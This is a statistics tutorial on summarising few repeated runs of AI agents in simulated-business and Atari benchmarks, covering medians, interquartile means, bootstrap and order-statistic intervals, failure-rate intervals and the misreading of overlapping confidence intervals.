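Even a perfectly measured median would be of little use here, because configurations that succeed 55% and 95% of the time both have a true median near 100, while one that succeeds 45% of the time has a true median of 0. The mean at least changes in proportion to the success rate. In this example its expected value is 60, but with five runs its standard error is about 22.

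EnterpriseArena comes close to this pattern because it scores any company that runs out of cash as zero. Han and colleagues describe the outcomes of several models as "near-binary". Nine of the eleven models survived in at most 20% of runs, so their medians would all be zero. The following table covers the five models that survived in 20% or 80% of runs. Dividing a model's mean score by its survival rate gives the average score of its surviving runs, in millions of dollars.

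| Model | Survival rate | Average score of survivors | Mean score of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 98.5 | 78.8 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 146 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 100 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 80.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 80 | 16.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B has the highest mean because it usually survives. Its surviving runs scored about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's only surviving run and well below GLM-5's. Its one failed run accounts for almost all of the reported standard deviation of $44.7 million, since the four surviving runs must have had a standard deviation of only about $9 million. A researcher trying to improve this agent should therefore concentrate on preventing failures.

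For results like these, it's more informative to report the success rate and the score given success. If failed runs score zero, the two multiply to give the mean:

mean score = success rate × mean score of successful runs

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, reports similar figures for merchants that must stay solvent for 50 periods. For each model, it gives the average final balance, the share of sessions that survived and the median period in which the others went bankrupt. With four sessions per model, the survival share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

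The score among successful runs can mislead on its own, because it depends on which runs succeed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents could find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the distances of galaxies from images. The study varied settings such as the instructions, time limit and language model, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished some runs but not others. Unfinished runs received no score, so the paper reports the completion rate separately from the average score of completed runs.

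For the small and medium models, a longer time limit raised the completion rate but lowered the average score. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time mainly lets an agent continue with an unproductive approach until it submits something.

This can happen without any run getting worse. Suppose five of a shop's ten runs survive, each ending at 100, and the other five go bankrupt and end at 0. A new prompt then saves three of the bankrupt runs, which end at 40. The survival rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the average score of survivors falls from 100 to 77.5. The mean over all ten runs rises from 50 to 62, which correctly shows that the new prompt is better.

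If failed runs have a natural score, as bankrupt shops do, a study can report this overall mean alongside the other two figures. If they don't, researchers can check whether the result holds among comparable cases. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their comparison using only configurations that completed under every time limit, and the pattern largely held. The main average in *SWE-Prometheus* excludes runs that broke the software, and the paper adds a comparison limited to cases where all the competing systems produced valid runs.

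### The interquartile mean and the Atari study

The *interquartile mean* is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) did much to popularize it in AI research. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, had long compared training algorithms on sets of Atari video games, usually with three to five runs.

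Agarwal and colleagues studied a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game, which gave 2,600 scores per algorithm. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs to see how much the results of a typical small study would vary.

The standard summary in this field was a median across games. Researchers rescaled each score so that 0 matched random play and 1 matched a human, averaged the runs within each game, and took the median of the 26 averages. This median describes performance on a typical game, unlike the median final balance in the simulated shop example, which describes a typical run.

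The Atari medians varied so much that Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed closer to 50 to 100 than to the 20 or 30 researchers had assumed would be enough. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, it took 25 runs for the median to show the improvement reliably. A 10% increase took 100 runs. The medians were also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

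"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean over the median, calculated from all runs on all games together. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median and detected the same improvements with far fewer runs. It also falls sharply if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half of the games, while the median can stay the same. The paper also recommends reporting bootstrap intervals and tests how often they contain the true value.

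A summary of a few repeated runs of one simulation also needs an interval, and a median can still hide very poor results in the lower half of the scores. The figure of 50 to 100 runs doesn't apply here, because it depends on how scores varied within and between those 26 games. The bias doesn't apply either, at least in the same form, because with an odd number of runs and scores that vary continuously, the median of repeated runs is equally likely to fall above or below the true median.

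The interquartile mean also averages far fewer scores in a single simulation. Five runs on 26 games give 130 scores, about half of which remain after trimming, while five runs of one simulated shop give only five scores before trimming. If the number of scores to drop isn't whole, software usually rounds it down, with the following results.

| Number of runs | What the interquartile mean becomes |
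|---|---|
| 3 | The ordinary mean, because no runs are dropped |
| 4 | The median, because only the middle two remain |
| 5 | The average of the middle three |
| 10 | The average of the middle six |

For the invented shops, this summary gives 51 for A, 73.3 for B and 107 for C. With five runs and normally distributed scores, its variance is about 14% higher than the mean's, compared with 43% for the median. One extreme run can't distort this summary much.

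But trimming can also remove the failures that a reader most needs to know about. In experiments on agents that explore simulated mazes, *SUN* (2026) found that one version of its method ranked second by interquartile mean but only fifth by median. That version collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. Trimming excluded those runs from the interquartile mean, but they still affected the median, presumably because it was calculated from the average score in each environment. *SUN* treats this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, which it describes as a measure of typical performance. Someone who needs a reliable method might prefer the median ranking because it reflects the collapses.

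Patterson and colleagues make this objection in general terms, asking whether researchers really want to know the interquartile mean or chose it because it requires fewer runs. Their main example is DQN, a well-known learning algorithm that occasionally failed catastrophically in almost every environment they tested. In a moon-landing game, some agents flew off into space, and in another game, some learned to jump off a cliff every time. Dropping these runs would hide a real weakness of the algorithm.

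They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of environments where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and report that its proposers intended it for that. In a single simulated business, all the bankruptcies may fall in the lowest quarter of runs, which the interquartile mean leaves out. A study that uses the interquartile mean or the median there should therefore also report the failure rate.

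## Computing a bootstrap interval for a median, and what three to ten runs can support

Studies that report a median with a 95% interval usually compute a *percentile interval*, the simplest kind of bootstrap interval. The steps for a configuration with five runs are as follows.

1. Draw five scores at random from the five observed scores, with replacement, so that the same score can come up more than once.
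2. Calculate the median of the five drawn scores.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, usually 10,000, and keep every median.
4. Sort these medians. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

For shop A, the first draw might be 4, 41, 41, 60 and 143, with a median of 41. The next might be 52, 60, 60, 143 and 143, with a median of 60. (If several runs share a world and the claim is about worlds in general, step 1 draws whole worlds instead.)

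The bootstrap is popular for medians partly because there is no convenient alternative. The standard error of a mean needs only the standard deviation and the number of runs, but the formula for the variance of a median requires the density of scores at the true median, and five runs are far too few to estimate a density. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, notes that introductory courses present the median early and then ignore it because there are no easy formulas for its confidence interval. The bootstrap needs no such formula and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The same few lines of code work for a mean or an interquartile mean.

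### Five runs need no simulation

When the number of runs is odd, the median of a resample is always one of the observed scores, so each of the 10,000 bootstrapped medians for shop A is 4, 41, 52, 60 or 143. Resampling only estimates how often each value comes up, and a short calculation gives the exact probabilities.

Suppose there are n runs. The median of a resample is no higher than the k-th smallest run if at least (n + 1)/2 of the n draws come from the k smallest runs. Each draw does so with probability k/n, so the number of such draws follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

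P(bootstrapped median ≤ k-th smallest run) = P(Binomial(n, k/n) ≥ (n + 1)/2)

With five runs and k = 1, the median is the lowest run only if that run comes up at least three times in five draws. This has the probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

With k = 2, the formula gives 0.317, so the second-lowest run has a probability of 0.317 − 0.058 ≈ 0.260. The remaining probabilities are calculated the same way.

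| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.058 | 0.260 | 0.365 | 0.260 | 0.058 |
| Shop A | 4 | 41 | 52 | 60 | 143 |
| Shop B | 48 | 66 | 71 | 83 | 95 |
| Shop C | 88 | 97 | 104 | 120 | 131 |

The lowest run makes up the bottom 5.8% of the bootstrapped medians, so the 2.5th percentile falls on it. By symmetry, the 97.5th percentile falls on the highest run. The 95% interval for the median of five runs therefore goes from the lowest score to the highest, which gives [4, 143] for A, [48, 95] for B and [88, 131] for C. These probabilities are the same for any five distinct scores, so a reader can write down the interval from the scores without a computer.

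Changing the confidence level often doesn't change the interval. With five runs, the lowest and highest scores each have a 5.8% probability of being the median of a resample, so every percentile interval above the 88.4% level covers the full range of scores, and the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals are identical. With three runs, that probability is 25.9%, and every level above about 48% gives the full range.

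The calculation also shows a weakness of the median in small studies. Making an extreme run more extreme doesn't change the median, but with five runs, the lowest and highest values are the endpoints of its interval. If A's best run had reached 243, A's median would still be 52, but its interval would be [4, 243]. The same thing happens in the MetaShare experiment on misstatements in company accounts. Four of the baseline's five errors lie between 0.366 and 0.371, and the lucky run is 0.309. The median's percentile interval is [0.309, 0.371], and the lucky run accounts for over 90% of its width.

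Some software reports the standard deviation of the bootstrapped medians as a standard error. For A this is 25.7, and about 70% of the corresponding variance comes from the resamples whose median is 143. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap distribution of a median depends heavily on the gaps between a few observations, and that its spread can differ greatly from the spread of the true sampling distribution.

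### True coverage with three to eleven runs

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. For the median, we can also calculate coverage by counting.

If the runs are independent and scores vary continuously, each run has a 50% chance of scoring below the true median. An interval from the lowest to the highest of five scores misses the true median only if all five fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. The interval therefore has 93.75% coverage, whatever the shape of the distribution.

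More generally, an interval from the j-th lowest run to the j-th highest misses on the low side if fewer than j runs land below the true median. The same can happen on the high side, so

coverage = 1 − 2 × P(Binomial(n, 1/2) ≤ j − 1)

Statisticians call sorted observations *order statistics*. In the table, the first formula gives the runs on which the percentile interval ends, and the second gives its coverage. For even numbers of runs, the bootstrapped median can be the average of two runs, so the ends sometimes fall between runs and the counting takes a little longer.

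| Runs | Nominal 95% percentile interval | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest to highest | 75% |
| 4 | Lowest to highest | 87.5% |
| 5 | Lowest to highest | 93.75% |
| 6 | Midpoint of the lowest two to midpoint of the highest two | 93.75% if the distribution is symmetric, otherwise at least 87.5% |
| 7 | Second to sixth | 87.5% |
| 8 | Second to seventh | 93.0% |
| 9 | Second to eighth | 96.1% |
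| 10 | Third to eighth, or slightly wider | At least 89.1% |
| 11 | Third to ninth | 93.5% |

Coverage doesn't rise steadily with the number of runs, because when that number is odd, each end of the interval moves by a whole run at a time. With seven runs, the lowest run is the median in 1.0% of bootstrap resamples, so the interval starts at the second-lowest. But the true median lies below the second-lowest of seven runs in 6.25% of studies, and above the second-highest equally often. With nine runs, the interval still starts at the second-lowest, and the chance of missing the true median on each side drops to about 2%. With eleven, the interval starts at the third-lowest, and that chance rises to 3.3%.

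A team that goes from five runs to seven therefore gets an interval with lower coverage. It could use the extra runs better by reporting the interval from the lowest to the highest of the seven results, which covers the true median 98.4% of the time.

A "95%" interval from three runs misses the true median in one study out of four. The interval already spans all three runs, so choosing different runs as its ends would not help. With eight models and three runs each, two of the eight intervals would miss on average.

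Ties don't lower the coverage of an interval whose endpoints are observed scores, so coverage is at least as high as the table shows even when several companies go bankrupt and score exactly zero. But an interval with high coverage can still be uninformative. In the earlier example, where runs end near 100 with probability 0.6 and at 0 otherwise, 91% of five-run studies contain at least one success and one failure. Their intervals extend from 0 to about 100, which is correct but gives the reader almost no information about the median.

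### Why more resamples add no data

Reporting "95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples" can make a study sound larger than it is. Five runs allow only 126 different resamples, ignoring order, so most of the 10,000 are repeats.

Hesterberg separates two sources of error. The original runs may not represent the configuration well, and the random resampling adds some noise. Drawing more resamples reduces only the noise. The bootstrapped medians stay within the range of the observed runs, so if those runs happen to lie closer together than the configuration's runs usually do, the interval will be too narrow however many resamples the analyst draws.

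The noise is still worth removing because doing so takes little computing time. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 resamples were enough for a confidence interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, because two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get substantially different answers. About 15,000 would give a 95% chance that the simulated tail is between 2.25% and 2.75%, where the intended tail is 2.5%.

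With nine runs, the number of resamples can change the interval. The probability that a resample's median is one of the two lowest runs is 3.0%, just above the 2.5% cut-off. In a simulation with 1,000 resamples, there is roughly a 15% chance that the simulated share falls below the cut-off, which moves the lower end of the interval to the third-lowest run. With 10,000 resamples, the chance is about 0.1%. The binomial formula removes this noise, but the interval's coverage is still 96.1%, because coverage depends on the nine runs.

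### Evidence from other small samples

The table applies to the median of repeated runs of one simulation. Published tests of bootstrap intervals mostly concern other summaries, and not all of their results apply to this median.

Agarwal and colleagues checked coverage on their 26 Atari games. They treated 200 runs of one algorithm as the truth, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs from them, and counted how often the 95% interval from a smaller set contained the value for all 200. Percentile intervals had good coverage with ten runs, for both the median across games and the interquartile mean. With three runs, coverage was too low, and the paper suggests that researchers might have to set a higher nominal level to get actual coverage of 95%.

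Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately within each game and then combine the games, so their intervals draw on 260 scores for ten runs on 26 games, and 78 for three runs. They consider the bootstrap less useful for a single task with few runs, because a handful of scores approximates the true distribution poorly. Their remedy for three runs is to raise the nominal level, but this doesn't work in a single simulation, where the interval already extends from the lowest run to the highest and can't get wider.

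For means, rare failures are the main danger. Patterson and colleagues trained the learning algorithm DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task in which about 5% of runs ended very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In their example, ten runs without a failure made the average look too high and the spread too small, and several kinds of 95% interval, including the percentile bootstrap, missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, and 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean, but 36% of twenty-run studies would still contain no failure.

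The sample Bernstein bound, which makes minimal assumptions about the distribution, gave an interval that contained the true mean. But the interval was so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap.

The median avoids this problem. Failures in 5% of runs hardly move the true median, and with ten runs its interval has at least 89.1% coverage whether or not the sample includes a failure.

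Percentile intervals for a mean are also too narrow when nothing unusual happens. Hesterberg gives two reasons. The bootstrap calculates the spread around the sample's own mean without correcting for the sample lying closer to that mean than to the true one, and it makes no allowance for the standard deviation being an estimate. With five normally distributed runs, these effects together make the interval about 63% as wide as it should be, and it misses the true mean about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With ten runs, it misses a little under 10% of the time.

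Bootstrap intervals are even less reliable when scores are skewed. Totty, Molyneux and Fuentes (2021), in *The Importance of Discussing Assumptions when Teaching Bootstrapping*, drew 10,000 samples of five from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The percentile interval contained the true mean in 79% of the samples. This rose to 86% with samples of ten and 91% with samples of twenty.

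With five runs, the percentile interval is much more trustworthy for a median than for a mean. It covers the true median 93.75% of the time for any continuous distribution, but it covers the true mean only about 85% of the time for a normal distribution and 79% for an exponential one. Hesterberg also treats the median as an exception, because its percentile interval usually ends on the same runs as an exact interval, or on adjacent ones. If a study switches from medians to means but keeps the same bootstrap code and five runs per model, its intervals will miss the true value more often.

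### Alternatives to the percentile interval

Every method below assumes independent runs. They differ in what else they assume.

| Method | Further assumptions | Main limitation with very few runs |
|---|---|---|
| Order-statistic interval | None about the shape of the distribution | Can't reach 95% with fewer than six runs |
| BCa bootstrap | The runs give good estimates of bias and skewness | Can drop a run that the interval needs |
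| Smoothed bootstrap | Scores vary continuously | Width depends on how much noise the analyst adds |
| t-interval | Scores are roughly normal | Estimates the mean, and changes with the scale |
| Bayesian model | A particular shape, and prior beliefs about its parameters | Five runs can't check the shape |

To compute an *order-statistic interval*, the analyst uses the coverage formula to choose which two runs form its ends, without resampling. For at least 95% coverage, these are the lowest and highest of six to eight runs, or the second-lowest and second-highest of nine or ten. The coverage is then between 96.1% and 99.2%. This seems the best default for medians because it makes the fewest assumptions and a reader can check it by counting. With five runs, it gives the same interval as the bootstrap, and the study can state the coverage as 93.75%.

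The *BCa* (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap can be worse than the percentile interval for a median, although it is generally considered an improvement. It replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with others chosen using estimates of skewness and bias. The bias estimate is based on the share of bootstrapped medians at or below the observed median, which should be about half if there is no bias. With five runs, this share is always 68%, because 36.5% of bootstrapped medians equal the observed median exactly. The correction wrongly treats the excess over half as bias.

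For shop A, BCa uses roughly the 15th percentile as the lower end, which is the second-lowest run, so the interval shrinks from [4, 143] to [41, 143]. An interval from the second-lowest to the highest of five runs has only 78.1% coverage. Some software avoids the error by counting ties as half.

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, compared eight bootstrap methods in a large simulation, using samples of 4 to 256 observations from several distributions. Among other things, they tested whether nominal 95% intervals had true coverage between about 92.4% and 97.3%, with a similar range for 90% intervals. For the median, the results over all sample sizes were as follows.

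| Method | Share of median tests failed |
|---|---|
| Double bootstrap | 7% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 14% |
| Percentile interval | 19% |
| BCa | 25% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 76% |

The *double bootstrap* did best. It bootstraps each resample again to estimate how often the interval would contain the true value, then uses that estimate to adjust the percentiles. But with samples of four, it still failed 81% of tests across all the summaries in the study, which also included means and standard deviations. The percentile, BCa and smoothed intervals failed every test at that size.

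No adjustment of the percentiles can fix this for the median. BCa and the usual form of the double bootstrap select different percentiles of the same bootstrapped medians, all of which lie within the range of the observed runs, so their coverage can't exceed 75% with three runs, 87.5% with four or 93.75% with five. Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval*, which uses more extreme percentiles in small samples, has the same limits. With seven runs it does help, moving the ends of the interval out to the lowest and highest runs and raising the coverage from 87.5% to 98.4%.

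The *smoothed bootstrap* can produce values outside the observed range, because it adds random noise to every score it draws. Hesterberg mentions normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s/√n (about 23 for shop A), where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If scores can't be negative, the analyst can add the noise to their logarithms instead. Smoothing makes little sense when many runs score exactly zero, since the noise would turn bankruptcies into small profits and losses. Hesterberg finds that smoothing improves the bootstrap distribution of a median somewhat, but the result is still not good.

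The *studentized bootstrap* divides each resampled difference by its own standard error. It is often the best choice for the mean of skewed data. In Totty and colleagues' samples of five from an exponential distribution, it covered the true mean about 94% of the time, though many of its intervals were extremely wide. Hesterberg reports that Efron and Robert Tibshirani recommend it for medians too. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's simulation suggests that it doesn't suit medians, at least in the standard form of the method. With only a few runs, it is hard to estimate a standard error for each resampled median. When one score fills most of a resample, the estimate can be zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous or undefined result.

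### Assuming a shape for the scores

A *t-interval* is the standard interval for a mean, with a multiplier that grows as the number of runs falls. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is close to 1.96 in large samples, 2.26 with ten runs, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. The interval is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution, where the mean and median are the same.

For B and C, the t-intervals are [51, 95] and [86, 130], close to their bootstrap intervals. For A, it is [−3, 123], although nothing suggests that A's typical balance is negative. Balances that compound are often closer to normal after taking logarithms, and a t-interval for A computed on the logarithms and converted back is [7, 196]. Both calculations are legitimate and use the same five runs, but they assume different distribution shapes. The order-statistic interval doesn't depend on that assumption, because taking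 logarithms doesn't change the order of the runs.

With three runs, a 95% interval for the median can be finite only if we assume a shape for the score distribution, and the resulting interval is much wider than the range of the runs. If scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the t-interval averages 4.4σ wide, compared with 1.7σ for the range. With five runs from the same distribution, both average about 2.3σ.

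Zrimšek and Štrumbelj concede that with four or eight observations, methods that assume a distribution's shape often outperform the bootstrap, even when the assumption is wrong. They add that samples this small don't matter to most practitioners. They do matter in agent simulations, where researchers could report a t-interval alongside the observed range. If the two disagree as much as they do for A, the conclusion depends on an assumption that five runs can't test.

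A *Bayesian* analysis makes its assumptions more explicit. The analyst chooses a shape for the distribution of scores and a *prior*, a distribution describing which parameter values seem plausible before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the runs gives a 95% *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and prior are right. This approach is useful when the analyst has real prior knowledge. For example, a team that has already run a dozen similar models in the same simulator knows roughly how much identical runs vary, and can use that instead of estimating the spread from five new runs. Without such knowledge, the prior and the assumed shape may influence the interval more than the runs do.

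### One-sided claims about a typical run

Many practical questions are one-sided. A shop owner may want to know whether an agent's typical run makes a profit, but not how large the profit could be. Such questions need fewer runs for the same level of confidence, because only one end of the interval can be wrong.

The lowest of five runs lies below the true median in 31 out of 32 studies. Shop C's lowest run is 88, so a researcher can say with 96.9% confidence that C's true median is above 88. A 95% confidence level requires at least five runs, because the lowest of four is above the true median 6.25% of the time. For the same reason, Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's distribution-free method couldn't produce a 5% bound for the median from four observations.

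The same counting can test whether a typical run beats a fixed target. All five of C's runs finished above the opening balance of 50. If C's true median were 50 or lower, the chance of this would be at most 1/32, or 3.1%. Four of B's five runs finished above 50. If B's true median were 50, the chance of four or more doing so would be 6/32, or 18.75%, so B's results are much weaker evidence that a typical run makes a profit.

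| Result | Chance of a result at least this good if the true median equals the target |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 runs above the target | 12.5% |
| 4 of 4 | 6.25% |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 18.75% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% |

Five runs can therefore support a claim that a typical run beats the target only if all five beat it, while ten runs can still support the claim if one falls short. The researcher has to fix the target before the runs, because afterwards it is always possible to find a number that all five beat.

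### Intervals for a failure rate

A simulation in which companies can go bankrupt also needs an interval for the failure rate, but the bootstrap can break down here. None of C's five runs ended below 50, so no resample of those runs contains a failure, and the 95% percentile interval for C's failure rate is 0% to 0%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) studies this problem for language model tests made up of right-or-wrong questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal, which justifies the common interval of the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The paper tests how well this interval works with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. It draws true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulates the answers to 80,000 tests in total, and checks whether several kinds of interval contain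 the true accuracy.

Both the CLT interval and the bootstrap interval contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some CLT intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width because a model had answered every question correctly or every question incorrectly.

Two other methods, the *Wilson interval* and a Bayesian interval, had about the right coverage. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed count, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. The Bayesian interval uses a prior in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This gave it an advantage in this test, because the prior matched the way the simulation drew the true accuracies, but the Wilson interval did well without a prior. Each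 method takes one line of code in standard software. The following table applies them to the invented shops.

| Configuration | Runs below 50 | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 0% to 80% | 12% to 77% | 12% to 78% |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0% to 60% | 4% to 62% | 4% to 64% |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0.4% to 46% |

After five clean runs, a failure rate as high as 40% is still plausible for C.

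Bowyer and colleagues studied questions with only two outcomes, so their results apply directly to survival and bankruptcy, where each run counts as one question. The results don't show that bootstrap intervals for a median balance are unreliable. With five runs, the counting argument gives such an interval 93.75% coverage. The study's results for grouped questions are also relevant to studies that repeat runs in a few shared worlds. When several questions concerned the same passage of text, the CLT interval had the wrong coverage in small samples, even with the standard correction for clustering.

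## Reading overlapping and separate intervals

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two models perform equally, and when each median comes from very few runs, separate intervals don't reliably show a difference. Most papers print one interval per model, and readers compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. They tend to treat overlap as a tie and separation as proof of a difference.

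### What a single interval means

Shop B's five runs give a median of 71 and an interval of [48, 95]. The interval estimates the true median, and it won't contain B's next run 95% of the time because single runs vary more than medians do. If six runs come from the same configuration, the sixth has a one-in-three chance of being the lowest or the highest, so the range of five runs contains the next run only 67% of the time.

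More runs make the mismatch worse. With ten runs, the interval for the median goes roughly from the third-lowest result to the third-highest, and it contains the next run about 45% of the time. The median estimate is more precise, but single runs vary as much as before.

The same applies to means. In the Business Arena results of Pan and colleagues, the 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean final net worth is $140,816 to $236,160, yet one of its ten runs ended below the $80,000 it started with. Someone planning to launch a single shop needs a *prediction interval*, which is a range for one future run:

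mean ± 2.26 × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/10)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gives about $30,000 to $347,000 if the scores are roughly normal.

If two teams each run shop B five times, the range of the first team's runs has a 93.75% chance of containing the true median but an 83% chance of containing the second team's median. The second chance is lower because the true median is fixed, while the second team's median has its own error. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the belief that a confidence interval predicts the results of future studies as a common misreading.

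The guide also lists the mistaken belief that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in the interval a study reports. Suppose two teams run the same configuration five times each and get intervals of [30, 50] and [55, 90]. The true median can't lie in both, so it can't have a 95% chance of lying in each. Corotto (2020) points out in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality* that the true value is either inside a given interval or not.

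Corotto also rejects the phrase "95% confident" as meaningless. That seems too strict, since the phrase is harmless shorthand for how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value. But a researcher who wants to give the probability that one particular interval contains the true value needs a prior, as in a Bayesian analysis.

Corotto describes a confidence interval as a significance test run backwards. The interval contains all the hypothetical true values that the test would not reject, so it works well for comparing a model with a fixed target, such as a shop's opening balance. Another model's score also comes from a few runs, so it isn't a fixed target.

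### Why overlap is a poor test

Suppose two estimates are independent and roughly normal, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its estimate, so the intervals separate when

gap between the estimates > 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

To test whether the two models differ, statisticians calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were really equal. By convention, they call the gap *significant* if p is below 0.05. The variances of independent estimates add up, so the gap has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and it is significant when

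gap > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The gap needed for significance is always smaller than the gap needed to separate the intervals, for the same reason that the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. If both standard errors are 10, a gap above 27.7 is significant, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 39.2.

Adding the standard errors would be correct only if the two estimates' errors were always opposite in direction and exactly proportional. Independent errors often go in the same direction and partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the two configurations run in the same worlds, their errors may go in the same direction more often than not, which lowers the true threshold further.

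When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, p is about 0.006. Requiring the intervals to separate is therefore about nine times as strict as using the usual 5% threshold. The table shows how this changes when one estimate is less precise than the other.

| Larger standard error divided by smaller | p when two 95% intervals just touch | Confidence level at which touching means p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
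| 1 | 0.006 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.021 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 92.7% |

Researchers have long made the mistake of treating the point where two confidence intervals touch as the boundary of statistical significance. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) reviews earlier work on it, including a paper by Schenker and Gentleman, who found the mistake in more than 60 articles in health sciences journals.

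### Intervals and rules designed for comparison

One remedy is to plot shorter intervals. If both standard errors are equal, intervals that extend 1.39 standard errors (1.96/√2) on either side of the estimate touch exactly when p is 0.05. Their confidence level is 83.4%.

MacGregor-Fors and Payton checked this by simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*. In a typical case, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples from the same population. The 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of pairs and the 84% intervals in 95.4%, so separation of the 84% intervals works like a test at the 5% level. The standard deviation in this case was only about 2% of the mean, which makes the scores almost perfectly normal. The result is therefore weak evidence for how the intervals behave with the skewed balances that simulated businesses often produce.

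Shorter intervals have other drawbacks. Cumming warns that readers will mistake them for 95% intervals because the error bars look familiar. The right confidence level for comparing two models also depends on the ratio of their standard errors, so no single level suits every pair in a study of 15 models. Corotto's "comparative confidence intervals" also account for the number of comparisons, but they use one pooled estimate of the spread for all groups, and in Business Arena the largest standard deviation is 3.5 times the smallest.

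The method fails for the median of five runs. An 83% percentile interval goes from the second-lowest run to the second-highest, and it covers the true median only 62.5% of the time. Two identical configurations would produce separate intervals in 21% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

Cumming prefers to keep 95% intervals and judge how far they overlap. The unit of overlap is the *arm*, the distance from an interval's estimate to one end, averaged over the two intervals. The p-value is about 0.05 or less if the overlap is no more than about half an arm, and about 0.01 or less if the intervals don't overlap. The half-arm rule is slightly cautious, because with large samples and equal widths p reaches 0.05 at an overlap of 0.59 arms.

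The rule applies to independent means, with at least ten observations in each group and interval widths that differ by no more than a factor of two. Cumming found similar rules for proportions and correlations. A study with three or five runs per model does not meet these conditions, and neither does one that reports medians.

Readers also need to check what the error bars show. Some papers plot one standard error on either side of the mean. If two such bars are equally long and just touch, p is about 0.16. Cumming's rule for these bars requires a gap of about one standard error. Other papers plot the standard deviation of the runs, which describes how much single runs vary and doesn't shrink as more runs are added. With ten runs, the standard deviation is 3.2 times the standard error, so these bars can overlap heavily even when the means clearly differ.

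### Overlapping intervals in Business Arena

Business Arena shows how much the overlap rule can miss. It ran each model ten times, giving the agent more than 60 tools for finding suppliers, buying stock, setting prices and answering customers. The agent's final net worth includes unsold stock at a discount. All the runs share a world seed, so the results apply to one simulated market.

Pan and colleagues report means with t-intervals, calculated as the mean ± 2.26 × standard deviation/√10. The table gives their results in thousands of dollars.

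| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 188.5 | 66.6 | 140.8 to 236.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 168.9 | 47.2 | 135.1 to 202.6 |
| Fable 5 | 164.2 | 34.1 | 139.8 to 188.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 126.0 | 28.3 | 105.7 to 146.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 117.5 | 18.8 | 104.0 to 130.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 112.3 | 42.6 | 81.8 to 142.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 36.7 | 67.7 to 120.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 31.8 | 70.3 to 115.8 |
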